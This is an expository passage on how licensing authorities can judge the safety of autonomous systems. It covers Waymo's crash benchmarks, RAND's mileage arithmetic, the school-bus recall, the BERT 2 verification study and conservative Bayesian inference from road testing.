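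A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should compare its rate with 3.3. If it used 1.9 instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% worse.

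Waymo builds its benchmark from police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights each part of a city by that part's share of Waymo's own driving. It counts crashes regardless of fault if something touched the Waymo car and the car was not parked.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
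|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact. Waymo's method also allows for random variation in the human figures, but this makes little difference because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

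The reductions vary widely by crash type. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and crashes of this type made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. They had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

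Comparisons with human drivers also depend on location. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. Most of that gap comes from the human drivers and the streets, so an authority in another city can't assume either figure will apply there.

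### The dispute over Waymo's figures

Waymo wrote the analysis itself, which is an obvious objection. It replies that the method has passed peer review, most recently for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The crashes come from reports that federal law requires, and the regulator can investigate if they look incomplete. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Waymo miscalculated. But outsiders still have to trust the company's mileage figures, because federal crash reports do not include mileage. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, recommend independent oversight and access to data for outside researchers. As of December 2025,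 they knew of only one company that had published enough for a rigorous analysis, so nobody could do the same for its competitors.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on a company's own reports, because they come from people seeking compensation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The study is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo. Waymo's newer cars explain little of the difference, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers in recent models with modern safety features.

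*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that file federal reports. If a company's cars have an unusually small share of junction crashes, they are probably better at junctions than in other situations. The results agree in direction with Waymo's, but they can't show that the cars are safe, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every situation would have the same mix.

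Critics can also question the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and it acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall by about a third and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, which would not change the conclusion. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, and the reductions there are at least as large.

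The criticism that robotaxis drive on easy routes was fair at first. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that the areas of San Francisco where an early fleet operated had crash rates below the county average. After the commercial launch, demand took the cars into denser districts, and the benchmark crash rate for their routes rose to more than 30% above the average. Waymo's weighting by location adjusts for this, but not for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Neither Waymo's data nor the benchmark includes much driving in snow.

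The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this as the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety, and points out that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. That is reasonable, but a licensing authority may want a machine to do more than beat an average that includes drunk drivers. The simulated comparison with an attentive driver in the previous section sets a higher standard, though only for the emergencies tested.

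Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. Waymo argues, correctly, that separating the miles by version would leave too few for useful statistics, but an average over several years could hide a recent release that is worse than the others. How much of the old record an assessor may apply to new software is a separate statistical problem.

### How many miles for deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. The standard account of this problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In it, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence,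 that a fleet is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A fleet that does have some fatal crashes needs much longer:

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
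| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test. A fleet that is only 5% safer needs 215 billion miles to demonstrate a lower death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving the cars before releasing them to the public. They recommended other methods, including simulation and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

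RAND's rate for human drivers, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, is not directly comparable with Waymo's 67 injury crashes over the same distance. RAND counts injured people rather than crashed vehicles, and its national average includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on city streets is 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles.

Ten years later, the fleets are larger than the hundred cars in RAND's example. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, bringing its total to almost 275 million. At RAND's human rate, that distance would produce about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would only just begin to count as evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. A large improvement is easier to demonstrate than a small one. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have an 87% chance of showing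 that it is safer within about 580 million miles, by having no more than two deaths. At its recent pace, Waymo could reach that distance in early 2028.

This doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, because their conclusion was about evidence *before* release, and Waymo has accumulated most of these miles by carrying paying passengers.

### Problems that appear only in service

Crash rates measure how often known kinds of harm occur. A field record also contains events that no tester thought to create, and these can be more useful to a licensing authority than the rate.

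On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The engineers had anticipated floods and the detector worked, but they had got the response on faster roads wrong. This single event led Waymo to shrink the operating domain as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places where they might meet such a flood.

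People also change their behaviour once they know how a machine reacts. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball had argued in 2018 that pedestrians would learn to step in front of cars that always stop for them. A test track can't reproduce this learning because it uses dummies as pedestrians. Data from the first year of operation can't rule it out either, since the habit may take longer to spread.

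Maintenance can introduce faults that were absent from the machine the authority examined. The Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, had a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The aircraft's design was badly vulnerable to a single wrong reading, so when the sensor misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down.

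Misuse is hard to study in a trial because participants know that someone is watching. Tesla's Autosteer, for example, only assists a driver, who must remain attentive, and many of its risks come from people who treat it as if it could drive by itself. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the regulator found that the controls on Autosteer might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

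### The school bus failure

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces the failure to an interaction between two features.

One feature was meant to stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had been present for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case followed on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a school bus that had not yet retracted its stop arm.

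Waymo's field monitoring detected that event. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, found the cause and wrote a fix, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

The filing doesn't describe the tests that the release had passed, but they probably missed the fault for several reasons. The fault arose from a combination of features that could each look sensible when tested alone, and it occurred only when the car stopped correctly and then drove on. The car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. It would also have passed most tests that counted only collisions, as many of Waymo's simulated comparisons do, because a car that passes a school bus illegally usually hits nobody.

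Millions of miles of earlier driving couldn't reveal the fault, because they came from software that made different predictions. The crash rate didn't reveal it either, because none of the illegal passes appear in the table of crashes above, even though they exposed children to the danger that the law is meant to prevent.

A formal requirement might have caught it. "While the stop arm is extended, remain stopped" is a clearer rule than "drive safely", and a run-time monitor could enforce it if the car recognises the bus and its signals. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

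Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the software fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. The freeway failure also recurred. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 and resumed freeway driving, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three of its cars entered another construction closure near San Francisco in November, and the state barred the company from its freeways. A claim that a repair works needs its own evidence, and in both cases the tests after the repair were not enough. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents.

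### Why disengagements are a poor measure

Before a company removes its test drivers, it has few crashes to count, so it may instead report disengagements, which are moments when the car hands control to the test driver or the driver takes over. Under rules that California adopted in 2014, companies testing with a driver had to report disengagements caused by a technical failure or needed for safety. Newspapers often ranked companies by the annual figures.

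A company can reduce its takeover rate without improving the car. Suppose its drivers take over twice per thousand miles in the city centre and once per ten thousand miles in the suburbs. If it drives half its miles in each, the overall rate is 1.05 per thousand miles. If it drives 10% of its miles in the centre and 90% in the suburbs, the rate falls 72% to 0.29, with the same software.

The number of takeovers also depends on the drivers. Nervous drivers take over sooner and more often than drivers who have come to trust the machine. The rate would therefore fall as drivers became less vigilant, even though testing would become more dangerous. Companies also differ in how they decide whether safety required a takeover. If a published rate affects a company's reputation, its drivers have a reason to leave the car in control when they should intervene.

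The measure also leaves out failures that neither the car nor the driver noticed in time, which are the ones that matter most once the car has no driver. It counts every takeover equally, whether it prevented a fatal crash or a slightly awkward lane change.

Individual disengagements are still useful because engineers can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, as Waymo did when it found gaps in its library of scenarios. The simulations produce a set of possible collisions to investigate, with a severity for each. These results help engineers improve the car. With a good simulator, they could also contribute to a safety claim, unlike the raw disengagement rate.

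### Permission earned in service

Some older industries have rules that let a good service record count towards approval. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, allows a developer to argue that a component is "proven in use". The developer has to show, from experience with a specific configuration, that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The old conditions of use must be close enough to the new ones, and there must be an effective system for recording failures.

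For a component that works continuously, the standard's most demanding level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this takes about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years for a single device. A manufacturer with 34,000 identical devices in service could accumulate those hours in a year, if it could be sure of learning of every failure. If users replace faulty sensors without reporting them, the manufacturer will undercount failures.

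Robotaxis accumulate enough operating hours to satisfy the rule, but their configuration does not stay fixed long enough. The software behind the school bus failure was in wide use for about two months before it was replaced. A developer could more plausibly use the rule for parts that seldom change, such as a brake controller. However, a controller that has worked well under human drivers may face a different pattern of demands when a machine is driving.

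Twin-engine aircraft are a more encouraging precedent. From 1953, American rules generally required them to stay close enough to an airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine, which ruled out many direct ocean routes. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began to approve flights up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 up to 180 minutes. These approvals, called ETOPS, depended partly on how often a type of engine had shut down in flight. The target for 120 minutes was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and for 180 minutes, 0.02.

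A measurable rate can support a claim about something too rare to measure. On a ten-hour flight with two engines at the lower rate, the chance that one shuts down is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about 1 flight in 42 million. Demonstrating this combined rate directly would take around 125 million flights without a double failure, but 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown would support the rate for a single engine.

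The multiplication is valid only if nothing disables both engines at once. ETOPS rules therefore also cover maintenance and discourage airlines from letting the same mechanic work on both engines during one visit. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a faulty engine installation caused a fuel leak. The crew glided to the Azores, and everyone survived.

The authority did not always require years of service. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute ETOPS before the aircraft's first passenger flight, based on its design and an extensive test programme. Under ETOPS, then, controlled experiments have sometimes replaced field evidence as the grounds for permission. This worked because engineers already understood how jet engines fail. The argument is harder to apply to a fleet of robotaxis, because the cars run the same software and several can make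 the same mistake on the same day.

### Evidence at the public's expense

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the pedestrians around it have not chosen to take part in its operation. Participants in the IDx-DR trial enrolled, and specialists graded images of their eyes separately, but nobody can offer equivalent terms to everyone who crosses a road. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* describes a Waymo car that was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school when it braked and struck a student. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the collision became part of the company's safety record.

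The main argument for accepting this drawback is that delay also harms people. If Waymo's benchmark is right, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 55 more crashes involving serious injury or death. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) extend the argument to systems that are not yet as safe, and ask how society should weigh small risks now against larger gains later. Waymo cites RAND's modelling to argue that waiting for a nearly perfect system would allow more harm overall.

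That argument holds only if the early system is at least nearly as safe as a human and improves through use. Neither is certain on the first day of service, when the authority has only proofs and experiments as evidence. Even if total harm falls, the people who bear the early risk may not be the ones who benefit, and the company gains revenue and data from both groups.

An authority can reduce the harm done before a fault is found by requiring companies to report illegal and dangerous behaviour as well as crashes. Waymo found the school bus fault before anyone was hurt because it was watching for cars that passed stopped buses. A rise in the crash rate would have revealed the fault only after children had been injured.

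## Checking the three methods against each other on one robot

Proofs, experiments and field records usually support different claims about a system, so assessors seldom see whether the three methods would agree. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) used model checking, simulation and trials with people to examine the same requirement on the same robot. The trials took place in a laboratory, so the study combines formal proof with two kinds of controlled experiment but has no field evidence.

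The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. It helps a person assemble a table by handing over a table leg. BERT 2 picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person should then look at the leg, take hold of it and pull gently. Before letting go, the robot checks that the person's head is turned towards the leg, that their hand is on it, and that its own fingers have shifted under the pull.

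Webster and colleagues required 95% of handovers to succeed in a hypothetical factory and 60% in a research laboratory. They chose a success rate because two models can produce the same yes-or-no result and still differ in important ways.

### Two models that disagreed

The formal model gave a success rate of 100.0%. It assumed that the person cooperated perfectly and, for lack of data, that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The modelled robot could also keep taking new readings for up to 100 seconds. If the sensors' errors are independent, all three sensors are right at the same time about 86% of the time, so a robot that can keep trying almost never runs out of time.

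The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated body and a simulated person. In early runs the object sometimes slipped from the robot's hand, a failure that the formal model did not include. The slips also showed that the test oracle, the program that judged each run, could miss an early drop because it started checking only after the sensors had confirmed that the person was ready. Webster and colleagues rewrote the oracle to start checking when the robot grasped the object, and 80 of the next 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

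Both results cleared the 60% threshold, but only the formal result cleared the 95% one. An assessor who had only the formal result would have accepted the robot for the factory.

To find out how often the object slipped, the team had the real robot grasp and carry it 100 times. The robot dropped it three times, so the formal model's rate of 0% was too low and the simulator's 20% was far too high.

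Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Video and sensor logs showed that the robot failed to detect the person's pull in seven of the other 12, the motion-tracking system lost the object in three, and the robot dropped the object in two.

If the handovers were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 94%, which is enough to reject the robot for the factory and accept it for the laboratory. The handovers may not have been fully independent, since one volunteer had four of the failures and four volunteers had none. The volunteers were also a favourable sample, because eight had experience in robotics and each had practised until they completed three handovers in a row.

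### Repairing the simulator

Webster and colleagues made three changes to the simulator:

- They replaced placeholder values for weights, materials and joint limits with realistic ones, so the robot dropped the object less often.
- They made the simulated tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings, to imitate the tracking failures in the trials.
- They lowered the minimum force with which the simulated person might pull from 5 newtons to 1, because the undetected pulls in the trials had been gentle ones.

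They could not recover the volunteers' actual forces from the recordings, so they found the last figure by trial and error, aiming for the failure rate seen in the trials. They then ran 500 simulations.

| Result | Trials with people | Repaired simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful handovers | 88 of 100 (88.0%) | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Object dropped | 2 of 100 | 8 of 499 |
| Pull not detected | 7 of 98 | 32 of 491 |
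| Object's position lost | 3 of 98 | 21 of 491 |
| Software crash | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 |

One simulated handover had both kinds of sensor failure, so the failures in the last column add up to one more than the number of failed runs.

The new crash occurred when the robot's control program failed to reach its motion-planning module within two seconds and had no instructions for that situation. If this happens once in 500 handovers, 100 trials have an 82% chance of missing it. Simulation was therefore the right tool for finding it, since each run took about 69 seconds and needed no volunteers.

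The simulation may have caused the crash by overloading the computer, in which case it may never happen on the real robot. Webster and colleagues treated it as real to be cautious. One event is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

### Repairing the formal model

The formal model needed changes to its structure as well as its numbers.

| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
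|---|---|
| Original, with guessed sensor accuracy | 100.0% |
| Sensor error rates taken from the trials | 100.0% |
| Each sensor gives one result per handover | 90.0% |
| 2% chance of dropping the object added | 88.2% |
| 0.2% chance of a software crash added | 88.0% |

Better data alone did not make the model's answer realistic. In the trials, an undetected pull meant a failed handover, and the 7.1% failure rate was per handover. The model applied that rate to every sensor reading and then let the robot try again. Its answer became realistic only when Webster and colleagues limited each sensor to one result per handover.

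### What the disagreements were worth

The team traced each disagreement to a false assumption. The gap between 100% and 80% revealed that grip failures had been left out and that the simulator's physics were unrealistic. The gap between 100% and 88% revealed that the formal model treated a failed handover as a temporary fault. Rechecking a proof's logic does not test its assumptions, so it would not have exposed either mistake.

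Checking the methods against each other works only if their models' errors differ. Webster and colleagues warn against running both a model checker and a set of tests on a single formal model, since any modelling mistake would then affect both results. Their simulator disagreed with the formal model because the simulator included physics that the formal model lacked.

They also conclude that the final agreement gives more confidence in the 88% than the trials would have given alone. That claim is much weaker. The formal model's last result is a product of four numbers:

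0.98 × 91/98 × 95/98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three are the rates at which the robot kept hold of the object, detected the pull and tracked the object in the trials, so the model splits the trial result into factors and multiplies them back together. Even the match to the first decimal place is partly luck. The model assumes that the two sensor failures occur independently, which makes its success rate about 0.2 percentage points higher than the trials', and the simulator's crash rate happens to cancel nearly all of this difference.

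The agreement between the formal model and the trials shows that the known failures are enough to account for the trial results. But it would not reveal an error that leaves the total unchanged, and the model still contains one. In the model, the robot can lose its grip only after the sensors have confirmed that the person is ready, whereas the real robot dropped the object before that. The model would therefore give a licensing authority the wrong figure for how often a table leg might fall before anyone was holding it.

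### A test that would supply independent confirmation

In its November 2023 guidance on computer models for medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes calibration from validation. Pras Pathmanathan of the FDA explained in the agency's January 2024 webinar on that guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, that calibration adjusts a model's parameters to fit data, while validation tests the model against data not used to build it. Good calibration can support a model's credibility, but often only as a complement to validation. By these definitions, the BERT 2 study ends with two calibrated models that still need validating.

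To validate both models, the team would have to freeze them, record their predictions, and then run new trials with new volunteers. If the models predict a rate of 88% and the true rate among the new volunteers is 80%, about 150 independent handovers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding people would be better than adding handovers per person, because failures were spread so unevenly among the first ten volunteers. The predictions should also cover each type of failure, so that too many drops could not cancel out too few tracking errors.

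At present, the 1-newton minimum is a figure that makes the totals match. A test under different conditions would be harder to pass by luck. For example, the team could fit a force gauge to the object, measure how hard new volunteers pull, and enter those forces into the simulator without further adjustment. If the simulator then predicted which pulls the robot would miss, that would support the explanation that gentle pulling caused the failures.

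### One requirement, three meanings

Webster and colleagues tuned their models only for the success rate. They did not try to reconcile the results for the robot's other requirements, and those results better show what an assessor would normally receive.

One requirement was that the robot must hand over the object if the person was ready. It did so in 88 of 98 trials and in all 446 simulations that tested the requirement, and the formal model gave a probability of 88%. The simulator's score was perfect because it counted the person as ready only when the robot's sensors reported it, so a pull that the robot missed was not a breach. In the trials, people judged readiness from what the volunteer visibly did.

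The converse requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person is *not* ready, matters more for safety. The formal model gave it a probability of 1, but almost no evidence supported that figure. Webster and colleagues had set the chance of a sensor wrongly reporting readiness to zero because the trials contained no such errors. But the volunteers were ready in every trial, so this kind of error could not have occurred.

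The most convincing agreement between the trials and the simulations was that BERT 2 sometimes started a handover too fast. It broke its speed restriction in 20 of 98 laboratory trials and 63 of 500 simulations, and nobody had tuned the simulator to match the trial result. The two tests were not fully independent because they used the same control code, but together they make it unlikely that the laboratory or the simulator alone caused the speeding. The formal model could not check the restriction because it did not represent speed.

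### A swarm that blocked the fire exit

A later project at Bristol shows how a yes-or-no comparison can hide a large discrepancy. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom and must never enter a marked zone in front of the fire exit. The team built its formal models from simulation data, so checking the models against the simulation was not an independent test. The more useful comparison was between ten detailed simulations and five runs with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

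| Average time per run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |

All three methods showed that the robots broke the rule, which was enough to justify redesigning the swarm. But the real robots crowded the buffer zone for four times as long as the simulated ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute such differences to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that build up during a run, and they note that it would cost too much to run more physical trials to see whether the gap shrinks. If a redesign keeps the simulated robots out of the forbidden zone, this unexplained gap will be a good reason not to assume that it will keep the real ones out too.

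### What current projects combine

Robotics researchers still rarely combine methods. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* that 31 of 181 papers (17%) used more than one formal approach, up from 13% in an earlier survey. That figure counts only combinations of formal approaches, such as model checking with theorem proving, not proofs checked against experiments.

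The June 2026 workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives a broader picture through 11 case studies. Its comparison table lists the methods and open problems for each one, and the projects fall into roughly these groups:

| Methods listed | Projects | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification, simulation and physical tests | BERT 2; arm for grasping space debris | Going beyond narrow tasks; carrying results over from simulation to hardware |
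| Formal verification and simulation | Underwater pipe inspector; nuclear inspection robot | Surroundings the robot can only partly observe; evidence acceptable to the nuclear sector |
| Formal analysis alone | Driving decisions; household assistant | Moving from abstract analysis to real traffic; homes and users that vary |
| Simulation with monitors or tests generated from a model | Warehouse robots; fire-fighting drone | Moving from a competition to industry; unreliable perception and approval to operate |
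| Simulation and physical tests | Mine inspection drone; French Army robot teams | Harsh underground conditions; guarantees for key behaviours |
| Written rules that clinicians can examine | Hospital triage assistant | Evaluation with real patients |

The table's row for BERT 2 omits the formal verification, but the accompanying description includes it. With that correction, only two of the 11 projects clearly combine all three of the methods that Webster and colleagues used. None lists a record from routine service, which is unsurprising for research prototypes. The open problems therefore mostly concern how a machine behaves outside the conditions its makers chose.

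The workshop report also describes using different methods for different components of a machine, as the plan for the driverless truck did. Its example is an autonomous rover, in which formal statements of what each component assumes and guarantees link the separate results. This lets engineers cover more of a complex machine than they could by applying every method to the whole. But they lose the main benefit of the BERT 2 study, because they cannot find disagreements between methods on a component that only one method has examined.

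The workshop report leaves open how to merge the results into a single judgement, including whether results from different techniques deserve different levels of confidence and whether the techniques verify the same property. BERT 2's three versions of "ready" give reason to doubt that they do. Before an assessor counts two results as agreeing, someone has to compare the exact conditions under which each method would have recorded a failure.

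## Combining proof, tests and field records in one probability

An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine a proof, a set of trials and a field record into one probability, once they have established that all three concern the same kind of failure. The assessor starts with a prior confidence in a claim, based on the proof and trials, then raises or lowers it by comparing how probable the field record would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

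Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. No proof or test justifies that much detail, so people tend to pick a convenient curve. One seemingly neutral choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 death per mile as equally likely. Anyone who adopts it is 99% confident, before the car has moved, that it will kill someone at least once every hundred miles on average. When the record contains few or no failures, such details of the prior can determine the result.

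*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only as much as the evidence supports, then adopts the least favourable complete prior that fits the statement.

### The least favourable starting belief

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to driverless cars. The engineers aim for at most ε deaths per mile. Proofs, simulations and track tests give the assessor a prior confidence θ that the car meets this goal. The authority wants to know whether the death rate is at most p, a looser limit than ε.

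Suppose θ is 90%. Many complete priors fit this, because the 90% could lie anywhere between zero and ε, and the other 10% anywhere above ε. If the car then drives n miles without a death, the assessor can find the worst of these priors by reasoning about each part.

The 90% should all sit exactly at ε, because a car with a lower rate would be even more likely to have a clean record, so the record would count for more in its favour. The 10% should all sit just above p. Between ε and p, the claim would be true. A car with a rate far above p would probably have killed someone already, so a car that only just breaks the limit is the hardest to rule out.

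That leaves two possible cars. One has a clean record with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ and the other with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach confidence c, the car therefore needs this many clean miles:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the RAND study's human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their goal is a car 100 times safer, so ε is 1.09 per 10 billion miles. With θ at 90%, the odds that the car meets the goal start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The driving record must therefore be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as probable for a car that meets the goal as for one with the human death rate. It reaches that ratio after 69 million miles without a death, a distance the safer car would complete without a death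 99% of the time and the other car 47% of the time.

The table gives the paper's results for θ at 10% and 90%, and fills in other values from the same formula.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a car with the human death rate has so clean a record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
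| 94% | 18 million | 82% |
| 95% | None | – |

The conservative method can require more or fewer miles than the 275 million required by the classical zero-failure rule, depending on θ. Requiring fewer miles weakens the road test, as the last column shows. A car with the human death rate has only a 5% chance of passing the classical test, but nearly an even chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. An authority that accepts 69 million miles therefore gets most of its confidence from the proofs and tests.

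The saving can be more useful when the limits are less extreme. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles, the limit is one in 1,000, and θ is 90%, about 830 miles without a failure are enough, compared with 2,995 under the classical rule. A single vehicle could drive either distance, and testers have a realistic chance of supporting a prior belief about one failure in 10,000 miles.

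### Stricter claims and the first death

No number of miles can support a limit stricter than the goal. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at most ε, so the whole 90% could sit exactly at ε, with nothing below it, and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability that starts at zero. A stricter claim therefore needs separate evidence. Limits just above the goal take a huge number of miles to support, because the two possible cars then behave almost identically. With θ at 90%, the conservative method needs more miles than the classical one for any limit less than about a third above the goal.

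A death changes the worst-case prior. Among cars that meet the goal, the worst case after a clean record is one that barely meets it. After one death, it is usually a nearly perfect car, because such a car would almost never have had the accident. Zhao and colleagues assume a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can fail on a motorway however good the software is.

For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, with θ at 90%, one death raises the distance the car needs to drive from about 186 million miles to 3.88 billion. The larger figure also depends on the floor, which hardly matters when the record is clean. A floor of 10⁻¹² would reduce the distance to about 2.2 billion miles, and with no floor, no distance would be enough.

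A single death is more damaging to confidence in a car that was believed to be nearly perfect. For example, the engineers may have been confident because they had proved that a certain kind of crash could not happen. If one then happens, some assumption behind the proof was false, and they should give up the confidence that rested on it. A company that blames bad luck and asks to continue testing would have to show why its prior confidence is still justified.

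Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the death rate is within a limit is different from the one that gives the highest average death rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other will get an answer that is too optimistic, even though the prior was chosen as a worst case.

### New software or a new city

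All this assumes one car in unchanging conditions. To handle a software update, Zhao and colleagues use two unknown rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The assessor adds a second belief, φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. The same calculation works for unchanged software in a new city.

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and θ was 90%, so the assessor is 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If φ is 80%, the least favourable prior contains three possibilities:

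- 70%: both versions exactly meet the goal.
- 10%: both versions just break the limit.
- 20%: the old version is practically perfect and the new one just breaks the limit.

The old version's clean miles are evidence against the 10% possibility but not the 20% one, because a practically perfect car would have had the same clean record.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Confidence in the new version before it drives | Further clean miles needed |
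|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million |

The paper gives the last figure as "around 170 million". This seems paradoxical, because the new version inherits the old one's clean record and is probably no worse, yet it needs more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed starting from zero.

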